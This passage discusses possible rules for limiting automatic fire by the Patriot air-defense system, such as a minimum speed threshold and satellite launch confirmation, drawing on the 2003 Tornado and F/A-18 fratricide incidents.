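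A rule based on measured speed and height also doesn't depend on the computer's label. A returning Tornado flies well below 500 meters per second, so the rule's minimum speed would have kept Patriot from firing automatically at the one it mislabeled as a missile in 2003. The crew could still have ordered the shot, as they probably did. To cover shots ordered by the crew, the rule would also have to require a further check, such as a call to another unit, before anyone fires at a slower track.

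A speed limit does not screen out false ballistic-missile tracks like the one that led to the loss of the F/A-18. In a crisis, a commander could allow automatic fire at apparent ballistic missiles only after a separate sensor, such as a satellite, had reported a launch. A missile fired from 300 km away flies for about four minutes, which may be long enough for the report to arrive. If the warning network fails, the crew would have to order the shot themselves or switch to unrestricted automatic fire. Someone has to choose between these options before the crisis, because there will be no time to discuss them when the missile appears.
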